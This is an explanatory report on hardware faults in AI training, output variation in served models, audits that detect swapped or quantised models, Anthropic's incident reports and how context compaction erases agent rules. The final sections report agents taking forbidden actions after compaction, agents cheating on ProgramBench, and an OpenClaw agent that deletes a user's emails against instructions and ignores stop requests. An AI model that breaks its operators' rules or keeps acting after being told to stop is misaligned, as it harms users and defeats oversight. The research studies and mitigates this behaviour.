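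As a safeguard, training software usually limits the size of the gradient by multiplying it by τ / ‖g‖ whenever its length ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold τ. If a fault makes the length infinite, this factor becomes zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that, in a cluster that combines gradients from thousands of GPUs, one faulty GPU could waste the work of all the others in that step. They did not test this, since their experiments used only one GPU.

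### Why a normal loss curve does not prove a clean run

Engineers often watch the loss for signs of trouble, but the loss is an average over a whole batch and can hide a severe error in a small part of it. If a fault doubles the loss on one text in a thousand, from 2 to 4, the average rises only from 2.000 to 2.002. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss differed by more than this between repeated runs without injected faults, by up to 0.003 at the same step for one small model and 0.009 for another.

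Faults that barely affect the loss at first can do the most lasting damage. Xia, Xu and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time in different parts of the model, in 1% of training steps. Faults in the value vectors and the multi-layer perceptron caused large jumps in the loss, most of which soon faded. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but led to the largest differences at the end of training. An error in a query or key changes which tokens receive attention. The shares of attention still add up to one, so no number becomes unusually large, but the model learns from wrongly weighted text.

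These lasting differences may still be small. Xia, Xu and colleagues compared them with the variation between clean runs, whose final losses differed by less than 0.0005. Altenbernd and colleagues found little lasting harm from faults in the forward pass, where the model computes queries and keys, but their clean runs varied by about 0.006, which could hide effects of this size.

Zheng and colleagues injected faults to test how well monitoring the loss detects them. It caught only 16% of them, and on average 127 steps late. By then, the software may have saved corrupted checkpoints, the copies of the model that engineers use to restart a run after a failure.

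A sudden jump in the loss can come from a faulty GPU, a software bug or unstable training. Engineers at ByteDance once started ten runs from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in six of them, at different points. A software bug would usually cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed that a GPU was defective.

None of these training studies tested the resulting models on long reasoning problems, so they cannot rule out that a model with a normal loss has become worse at reasoning.

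### Stress tests

The simplest way to find a defective GPU is to take it out of training and check its results on calculations with known answers. Such tests miss many faulty devices. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the manufacturer's tools caught 30% of the defective GPUs, an intensive matrix-multiplication test called GPU-Burn caught 20%, and PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose faults, caught 37.5%.

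Lei and colleagues cite an earlier ByteDance study in which the manufacturer's diagnostics caught about 70% of faulty GPUs. But in their own test of eight machines known to be faulty, the diagnostics identified only two. They explain that these machines had already passed strict tests before entering the cluster. A test can be expected to perform poorly on machines whose faults earlier tests missed, so differences in screening could account for much of the gap between the studies.

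Tests can also miss faults that rarely cause errors. If a GPU makes an error in a fraction p of test runs, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU, and the loss went wrong in only one run. At that rate of 2%, ten test runs would miss the fault 82% of the time. More runs help only if the test uses the operations and input values that trigger the fault.

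### Replaying the original workload

Zheng and colleagues designed SDCHunter, a system that repeats the training steps in which a problem appeared, with the same model and data. It relies on deterministic training, in which healthy GPUs give bit-for-bit identical results when they repeat a calculation. This requires fixing the random choices and the order of every addition, since a different order can change the rounding. Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%.

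SDCHunter works as follows:

1. When training crashes or the loss behaves strangely, it reloads a recent checkpoint.
2. It divides the cluster into two halves, each containing complete copies of the model, and gives both halves the same data.
3. Each half repeats fewer than 100 training steps. The software computes a short fingerprint of the numbers that pass between successive parts of the model.
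4. If the fingerprints from corresponding groups of GPUs differ, at least one group is faulty. If it is unclear which one, a third group repeats the calculation to break the tie.
5. Engineers remove the suspicious group and resume training from a checkpoint that they have verified.
6. Away from the main run, the system compares the suspicious group with a healthy one layer by layer. The first number that differs leads to the faulty GPU.

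SDCHunter's two stages avoid the slowdown of checking everything in detail. Fingerprinting the output of every operation slowed training by 684%, while the first stage slowed it by less than 4%. Detailed checks could also hide a fault. They lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs, probably because they changed the timing of the computation.

The SDCHunter system had identified 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. Training could resume within an hour, and finding the exact GPU took less than another hour. The system also identified all the confirmed defective GPUs in their comparison, but this is limited evidence of its accuracy because the comparison could not include defective GPUs that no method had found. It caught 91% of artificial faults, for which the correct answer was known.

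SDCHunter's main limitation is that it starts only after a visible failure. Fifteen of the 18 incidents AEGIS found caused no visible failure, so they might never have triggered a replay.

### Checking a matrix product with a sum

AEGIS checks calculations during training. Its main check for matrix multiplication works like the checksum that Huang and colleagues describe, but compares the sums of rows instead of columns. Let A and B be matrices, and let **1** be a column of ones, so that multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows. Then

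(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

To see why, write out the sum of row i of the product AB. Each entry is a sum over k, and the order of the two sums does not matter in exact arithmetic:

Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢₖ bₖⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ (Σⱼ bₖⱼ)

The left side adds up a row of the finished product. The right side first adds up each row of B and then multiplies by A. For example, let A have rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and B have rows (1, 4) and (2, 1). The correct product has rows (4, 9) and (7, 7). Suppose a fault changes the 9 to 25.

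| Row | Correct product | Product with fault | Sum of faulty row | Check from A(B**1**) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9 | 4, 25 | 29 | 2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13 |
| 2 | 7, 7 | 7, 7 | 14 | 1 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 14 |

The mismatch of 16 means that the first row contains an error. Applying the same method to the columns gives 11 and 32 for the faulty product, but the check gives 11 and 16. The error must therefore be in the first row and second column, and subtracting 16 from that entry restores the 9.

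The check takes little arithmetic. Multiplying two matrices of n rows and n columns requires n³ multiplications, while calculating A(B**1**) requires only n², plus some additions. For n = 4,096, the check adds one multiplication for every 4,096 in the matrix product.

### How AEGIS avoids false alarms

Rounding can make the two sums differ even on a healthy GPU. Between 128 and 256, BF16 can represent only whole numbers. If the exact entries in a row are 129.4 and 130.3, the GPU stores them as 129 and 130, which add up to 259. The other calculation uses a more precise format and gives 259.7.

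Longer rows make the problem worse. In a row of 4,096 such entries, the rounding errors typically add up to about 18. A tolerance of 5 would trigger an alarm on most healthy rows, while a tolerance of 60 would miss many real faults.

Even when the inputs to a matrix product are in BF16, the GPU adds up the products in 32-bit floating point and rounds the result to BF16 only at the end. AEGIS calculates its sum before this rounding, when the entries are still 129.4 and 130.3. At this size, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 65,536 times closer together than neighbouring BF16 numbers. In tests with injected errors, checksums calculated from BF16 outputs reached a similar detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

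After a mismatch, AEGIS saves the suspicious part of the calculation and repeats it later, mostly while the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data. It reports an incident only if the two results differ in any bit. Its tolerance rises after a suspicious result and falls again when no more appear.

Another check uses the fact that each token's attention shares add up to one. In the backward pass, the gradient of the values is dV = PᵀdO, where P is the table of attention shares and dO is the gradient of the attention output. Since every row of P adds up to one,

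**1**ᵀdV = (P**1**)ᵀdO = **1**ᵀdO

Each column of dV must therefore have the same sum as the corresponding column of dO. An error in calculating the shares usually breaks this equality, so one comparison checks several operations with little compute.

A simpler method found 12 of the 18 incidents. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again in the backward pass. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two versions, which should be identical. This check covers operations other than matrix multiplication and adds little computation. It can't be used when a model is only answering questions, because there is no backward pass.

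AEGIS slowed training by up to 2.6% in tests with all its matrix checks switched on. ByteDance reduced the slowdown to 0.86% in production by checking only a random sample of operations. Sampling works better for defective GPUs than for one-off faults, because the system has many chances to catch a defective GPU. If AEGIS checked one matrix product in ten, it would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of checking at least one of 50 corrupted products. But any errors before the first one it caught would already have affected the weights.

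Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines and found them unreliable. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest this was because the faults lay outside the matrix-multiplication units. Low precision may be another reason, since Lei and colleagues never located an incident with checksums calculated from BF16 outputs.

### Checks while a model is answering

Huang and colleagues propose using checksums only for the most fragile matrix products in a model, such as the down-projection. In their fault-injection tests, this prevented between 80% and 90% of the accuracy loss. The protected products made up about 31% of the matrix arithmetic, so the checks should add roughly a third as much overhead as full protection. This estimate is based on the number of operations, and they did not measure running time.

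In *ReaLM*, Xie and colleagues also accept that some errors are harmless. They use checksums to estimate the size and number of the errors, and the chip repeats a calculation only when the errors are likely to affect the output.

Huang and colleagues also propose generating the first token of an answer twice. After reading the prompt, the model processes the prompt's last token again, using the stored keys and values (the KV cache) for the earlier tokens. If the two output tokens differ, the system discards the attempt and starts again. This caught 82.2% of the harmful faults that the researchers injected during prefill or at the first token, and increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the KV cache, which both passes used, so both could produce the same wrong token.

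Comparing the first token of two attempts is useful for multiple-choice questions, where that token is often the whole answer. It offers much less protection for long reasoning, because it checks only one token even in an answer of 10,000. It also assumes greedy decoding, because two sampled attempts on healthy hardware can differ unless they use the same random numbers. If a defective GPU makes the same error both times, the tokens will match and the check will miss the fault.

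### What the training records imply for deployed models

All the fault rates above come from training clusters. GPUs used to answer users' questions may fail more or less often, because they perform different operations under different loads. A rough calculation can still show how important it is for operators to find a defective device quickly.

ByteDance found one faulty GPU per 2.7 million GPU-hours. Suppose GPUs in a deployed service became defective at the same rate and each stayed in use for 30 days, or 720 hours, before anyone removed it. Defective GPUs would then do about 720 / 2,700,000 of the work, or one part in 3,700. Even if all their answers were wrong, average accuracy would fall by less than 0.03 percentage points.

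A service that produced 100 million answers a day would return about 27,000 of them from defective GPUs. Many would be correct, because some defective GPUs rarely make errors. If the operator found each defective GPU within a day instead of 30, that number would fall to about 900.

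## Deployed services: run-to-run variation, outside audits and incident reports

Engineers who suspect a faulty chip in their own cluster can repeat a calculation on another chip, but people who use a model through a company's service see only its answers, which can vary even when nothing is wrong. They need to know how much an unchanged model's answers vary before they can recognise a fault or an undisclosed change.

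### How much an unchanged model varies

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so the same question should always get the same answer. Horace He and colleagues tested this in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

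The cause was the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. A GPU splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so a user can't see or control it.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attributed run-to-run variation to the unpredictable timing of parallel operations on the chip. Horace He and colleagues disagree. They multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result each time. When they replaced the model's operations with batch-invariant ones, whose order of addition does not depend on the batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The batch-invariant operations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time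 for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

Yuan and colleagues showed that the differences can affect accuracy, whatever the mechanism. They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH-500, BF16 | MATH-500, 32-bit |
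|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two distilled models write long chains of thought and varied the most, especially on the 30 AIME problems. A standard deviation of 9.15 points is about what 30 coin tosses would produce (9.1 points). This estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 runs, but it makes a single AIME score very weak evidence that a service has changed.

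Calculating in 32-bit floating point removed almost all the variation. In BF16, over 90% of the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 answers diverged at some point when the settings changed, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit. However, 32-bit calculation takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in BF16 and converting each one to 32 bits just before use, which needs 34% less memory than using 32-bit throughout.

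Individual answers can change even when the average score is stable. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct at temperature 0 on 3,380 questions from five benchmarks, using vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. Restarting the program changed whether the model's answer was correct on 1.38% of the questions, and sending the same questions in a different order did so on 1.72%.

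Rane also changed seven server settings, one at a time, none of which would affect any answer in exact arithmetic. One change was to reuse the KV cache when several prompts begin with the same text. Each change switched 1.47% to 1.78% of the questions, about as many as reordering did. On one GSM8K problem, the model gave the correct answer, 26, in three separate runs. With cache reuse, it added one word to a sentence that restated the problem, then calculated 13.

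Rounding had a larger effect. Storing the KV cache in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, switched the answers to 3.36% of the questions, and using FP8 weights switched 3.38%. Accuracy hardly changed because the switches mostly cancelled out. Compared with one of the reference runs, the FP8 cache turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong.

With batch-invariant operations, restarts, reordering and the seven changes of settings no longer altered any tokens. The FP8 cache still switched the answers to 3.91% of the questions, so those switches must come from the lower precision. The batch-invariant version was only about 4% slower, a much smaller slowdown than in the 2025 test, although Rane used a different model on a GPU that was also running other jobs.

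Long answers were the least stable. Under the seven settings changes, answers to 4.5% to 6.5% of the MATH-500 questions switched, compared with less than 0.5% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Rane tested one small model on one consumer GPU, so the rates may not apply to large commercial services.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also reports run-to-run variation in a commercial service, where two OpenAI models repeatedly judged the same material. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini reversed its judgement 2.8% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 7.9%. Batching and rounding are the likely causes, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

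### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose a change to a service lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 78%. An evaluator tests the service before and after the change on two separate samples of questions. The number of questions needed in each sample is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. The result is

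n = 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1716) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,500

which is nearly five times the size of the GSM8K test set.

Asking the same questions both times is much more efficient, because most answers stay the same and only the ones that switch carry information. If a share w of all answers turns from right to wrong and a share r turns from wrong to right, the evaluator needs about

n = 7.84 · [(w + r) − (w − r)²] / (w − r)²

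questions. With w = 6% and r = 4%, accuracy again falls by two points, but n is only about 1,950.

McNemar's test makes this comparison by dividing the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. Of 1,950 answers, 117 would turn wrong and 78 would turn right, which gives 39 / √195, or 2.8. A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and compared only the two accuracies would get 1.5 from the same results, which is not significant.

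Small benchmarks cannot detect such a loss in a single run. With 30 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points, more than three times the loss.

Ordinary variation also complicates paired tests, because some answers change between runs of the same service. Rane compared three runs of an unchanged setup and found that one pair differed on 25 questions and another on 62. An automated check that used the pair with the fewest differences as its standard for normal variation wrongly reported the remaining run as a changed service. Rane recommends at least three reference runs, some with the questions in a different order.

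*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) advises evaluators to compare task results rather than exact text, unless the application requires identical text. In Rane's experiment, comparing texts would have flagged about a quarter of the questions after a simple restart.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Many companies sell access to the same open models. An auditor who suspects that a company has quantised a model or replaced it with a cheaper one can run the published weights and compare the outputs with the company's.

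Benchmarks are poor at detecting small changes to a deployed model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that usage limits and budgets keep auditors from repeating benchmarks often, and that a dishonest provider could use a cheaper model for only some requests. Suppose a 4-bit version loses two points of accuracy and the provider uses it for half its traffic. The average then falls by one point, and an auditor needs about 25,600 questions in each of two independent samples to detect the drop, instead of the 6,500 needed if the provider used the 4-bit version for all its traffic.

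Other methods compare the answers themselves, whether or not they are correct. Gao and colleagues (2025) send the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy, then measure how often the texts agree. In a simplified version, where every answer is a single token, the measure is

D = P(two reference answers match) + P(two service answers match) − 2 · P(one of each match)

If the reference copy answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while the service gives each answer half the time, D is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. To allow for chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones. Gao and colleagues used this method and found that 11 of 31 services offering Llama models produced different output from Meta's published weights.

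*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of a service's answers among answers from a reference copy of the model. If the service runs the same model as the reference copy, every rank is equally likely. The test detected a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9b more reliably than competing methods, including when the provider mixed it with the original.

*DiFR* (2025) compared, token by token, about 500,000 tokens from each of several providers of Llama-3.1-8B with a local BF16 copy. The providers' scores varied substantially. A high score can result from heavy quantisation or from a harmless difference in how the provider formats the prompt.

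Audits can raise false alarms when a provider serves the correct model but adds its own instructions to the prompt. In an experiment on this called AgentProv, cited in *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026), Gao and colleagues' method wrongly rejected the model 67% of the time and the rank-based test 53%.

### Tracking token probabilities over time

An auditor without a reference copy can compare a service with its own past. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and request one token. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate from one request to the next, so the method averages them over several requests and calculates

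S = average over tokens of |mean before − mean after|

If the averages for three tokens move by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, S is 0.2. A shuffling test again shows whether a difference this large is likely to be due to chance.

In tests on five open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a small set of algebra questions and $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

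Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 real services every hour for more than four months. Six providers accounted for 36 suspected changes. One of them, Fireworks, had nine suspected changes across 14 services, or about two per service per year. The researchers did not try to distinguish a new model version from quantisation, different chips or a software update, and their method cannot do so.

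Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a website that passes requests on to many providers, returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method for the rest, which looks for prompts where two tokens are almost tied. Leaving other tokens aside, the probability of choosing the token that leads by a score of d is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

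where T is the temperature. Suppose a small change in the model gives one of two tied tokens a lead of 0.1. At a temperature of 1, its probability rises only from 50% to 52.5%, but at 0.1 it rises to 73%, which an auditor can detect from a modest number of one-token answers. The researchers used the method on 131 services from 34 providers. The near-ties that make a model's answers unstable from run to run are therefore also a cheap way to detect changes.

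### The same model from different providers

Parikh studied the simpler question of whether a service runs the model it advertises. Models have characteristic one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound". Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then used those frequencies to find the model most likely to have produced a new set of answers. With forty answers, this method identified the right model 92.5% of the time.

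In October 2026, Parikh applied this to 96 services on OpenRouter that offered 13 open models, at a total cost of $7.20. Ninety-two of the services matched the model they claimed to offer. One advertised Llama 4 Maverick but ran Gemma 4, a model from a different company. Another matched the advertised model with its reasoning switched off, and the remaining two cases were unresolved.

A quantised model usually still resembles its original more than any other model, so a match does not mean that two services are equally good. Eighteen of the 92 matching services gave measurably different answers from other providers of the same model. Reasoning settings were one source of difference. Of 15 services offering DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned on nearly every request, three never did, and one did on 38% of requests. For hard problems, these settings could matter more than the number of bits per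 weight.

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) also reports that the quality of the same open model varies between providers, and that the differences depend on the task and change over time. An audit therefore describes quality only at the time of testing, and the best provider for one task may not be the best for another.

Moonshot AI, the company that develops the open Kimi models, checks other providers against its own service. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an early version of the check sends a fixed set of requests to a provider and compares when and how the model uses tools. One of its measures is the F1 score:

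F1 = 2 × requests where both call a tool / (Moonshot's calls + the provider's calls)

For example, if Moonshot's service calls a tool in 1,286 cases and a provider's in 1,200, and both do so in 1,150, the score is 2,300 / 2,486, or 0.93.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives results for Moonshot's own service, which made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests, all correctly formatted. When a developer ran the same model in vLLM with default settings, tool use was so much worse that the developer called it "broken". The weights were the same, so the fault lay in the software around them.

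The company later released a broader set of tests, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. They cover image processing, tool use and programming as well as the 2025 AIME problems. The AIME test allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer so that it can expose quantisation damage and KV-cache bugs that short answers can hide. It runs each problem 32 times, and Moonshot's own service scored 98.4%. With 960 answers, the standard error at that score is about 0.4 points, so a provider that scored 96% on the same problems would clearly stand out.

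Moonshot reports widespread differences between its own service and those of other providers. It found that wrong temperature settings and similar errors, not the model itself, caused many of the unusual scores that users had reported. The company competes with the providers it tests, so it has an interest in finding faults. But most of the tests are public, so a provider that disputes a result can run them itself. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

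### What Anthropic reported about its own services

Audits show that a service has changed, but the company that runs it can look inside its own systems for the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) are detailed accounts of periods when Claude's answers got worse. Each describes three separate problems.

| Problem | Dates | Share of requests affected |
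|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long contexts | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8% for Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Not published |
| Compiler bug in the choice of tokens | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Not published |
| Lower default level of reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Not published |
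| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Not published |
| Instruction to write shorter responses | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Not published |

The routing error affected few requests until 29 August, when a change in how Anthropic distributed requests made it more common. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic does not explain why these servers handled short requests badly. It had installed the fix on all platforms by 18 September.

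The wrong TPU setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some of the code the model wrote contained obvious syntax errors.

The compiler bug came from a mismatch in precision. Claude's token probabilities were in BF16, a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could be excluded from selection. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 it corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain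 batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 problems for several reasons. The benchmarks were too noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, as models do in many fault-injection experiments. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

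The routing error was hard to detect at first. If Claude normally answered 80% of test questions correctly and got every misrouted question wrong, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower its accuracy to 79.4%. Detecting that drop would require about 62,000 questions in each of two independent samples.

The problems in 2026 affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API that developers use to access the models directly. Two of the problems resemble conditions that researchers have studied in experiments. In March, Anthropic lowered the default level of reasoning to reduce waiting times, although its tests had shown that this slightly lowered performance. Users disliked the loss, and the company later called the change the wrong trade-off.

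In one incident, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from its context. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to save time and money, but it kept doing so at every later turn. Claude continued the task without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug because it appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took over a week.

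The instruction to be brief limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final response. Several weeks of testing had shown no drop in performance. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic attributes none of the six problems to a defective chip. This suggests that errors in software and settings cause more of the failures users notice than defective chips do. It is weak evidence about hardware faults in general, because a rare wrong answer from a defective chip would probably not lead to many complaints.

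### What audits and company reports can miss

Hourly probes would have had trouble detecting the routing error, which affected 0.8% of requests. One probe an hour would have reached a misconfigured server about once every five days, too rarely to shift an average much. Even in the worst hour, each probe had only a 16% chance of reaching one. A one-token probe could not have detected the deletion of reasoning, because that bug occurred only in long sessions with an hour's pause.

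Outsiders also have no reference copy of a closed model. They can compare the service only with its own earlier behaviour, so a fault present from the first day would look normal.

Companies decide what to disclose and when. In early September 2025, Anthropic said on its status page that the routing error affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a growing impact from 29 August (quoted in Willison, 2025). The 16% figure appeared only in the later postmortem. Nolan (2026) reported the complaints about Claude in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* nine days before the company published its explanation, which did not give the share of users affected.

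Published incident reports cannot show how often services fail. Both of Anthropic's investigations began with user complaints, and a problem that lowered accuracy by one percentage point without producing strange text might never have prompted a complaint.

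## Whether these failures affect safety

Safety depends less on whether a model gets maths problems right than on whether agents keep to their rules, whether models refuse harmful requests, and whether people can tell from a model's reasoning what led to its answer. Most of the evidence on these questions concerns compaction and quantisation, not hardware faults.

### Rules that disappear in a summary

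Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still obey a rule after software has replaced their conversation history with a summary. In one scenario, the conversation with a company's assistant begins with a rule against sending email outside the company's domain. After several routine tasks, the software summarises the history. The user then asks the assistant to email an external lawyer and supplies everything it needs. The assistant responds with a single tool call, and the software checks whether the recipient's address is outside the domain without executing the call.

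Five of the nine scenarios use company rules that forbid otherwise normal actions, such as spending more than $100 or writing emails in a language other than English. The other four use general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database and not disclosing a customer's social security number.

None of the seven models broke the rule when it was in the full context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. The table compares this with runs in which nobody had stated a rule.

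| Model | Forbidden action with no rule | Forbidden action after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All models | 47% | 30% |

DeepSeek and Kimi took the forbidden action more often after compaction than when they had no rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule. But each rate comes from only 27 runs, and the difference is six runs for DeepSeek and three for Kimi, so it may be due to chance.

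Losing the rule seems to cause the violations. Agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary omitted it, and in none of the 90 runs where the summary kept it. Chen also gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and it took the forbidden action in 60% of runs. Putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero.

How often an agent breaks a rule depends heavily on which model wrote the summary. In the main test, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule when it continued from its own summaries, but it did so in 53% of runs when it continued from DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. This is slightly too strong, because agents also differed when they continued from DeepSeek's summaries. DeepSeek itself broke the rule in 93% of runs and Claude in 33%.

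When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Some agent software never compacts the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and rules placed there survived every time. When rules were in a user's message instead, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points.

Compaction also raised violations of company rules by 50 points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. Training already makes models unlikely to delete a production database, but it doesn't cover a particular company's ban on purchases above $100. A test that covered only general safety norms would miss most of the effect.

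Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, stores the rules separately and inserts them word for word after each compaction. It adds about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. It did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary context. The method works only for rules stated explicitly enough to copy.

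The 30% figure is not an estimate of how often deployed agents break rules, because the summaries were unusually short and every run ended with a request for the forbidden action, which may be rare in practice. However, the effect also occurred outside Chen's own software. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

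### Lost rules in longer tasks

Salle and colleagues looked for the same effect in their much longer programming tasks. In ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code, the first message contains three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or derive its version from the original. The first summary omitted 0.92 rules on average and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summariser had instructions to keep lasting constraints.

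Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. These differences may explain part of the rise from the first summary to the tenth, because GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often at the lowest threshold and so probably produced a larger share of the late summaries. But losses can also accumulate within a run, because each summary builds on the previous one and nothing restores a missing rule.

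The missing rules did not explain the cheating in these experiments, because the agents that cheated began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues point out that cheating could cause rules to go missing, since an agent in the middle of a forbidden action may be less likely to restate the rule against it. Their results show that rules disappear during realistic tasks, but not that the agents behaved worse as a result. The evidence that missing rules worsen behaviour comes from Chen's shorter and more artificial scenarios.

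### Why a prohibition is easier to lose than a goal

In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, summaries omitted only 6% of the features users requested, but 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of their statements about what the agent should leave alone.

Their explanation is that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent needs its goal at every step, but it needs a prohibition only when the forbidden action becomes an option.

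When truncation removes a feature requirement from an agent's context, the agent can often recover it from files on disk. A prohibition is harder to recover because obeying it means not doing something, which rarely leaves a trace in the files. For example, an agent that has avoided the internet for six hours has no file showing that the internet was off limits.

An agent that loses its goal soon stalls or builds the wrong thing, whereas losing a prohibition removes an obstacle, so the agent may work more smoothly and may even score higher on a benchmark.

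Conversation length may also be a cause. Chen cites Gamage (2026), who found that prohibitions lose their effect as a conversation grows, even without compaction, while instructions to do something remain effective. Chen did not see prohibitions weaken in GLM-5.1, but the uncompacted conversation in that test was only 5,900 tokens long.

### A deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, said in February 2026 that she had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw is a program that runs AI agents on a user's own computer. In her account, which Willison quotes, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It then deleted emails and carried on despite several messages telling it to stop.

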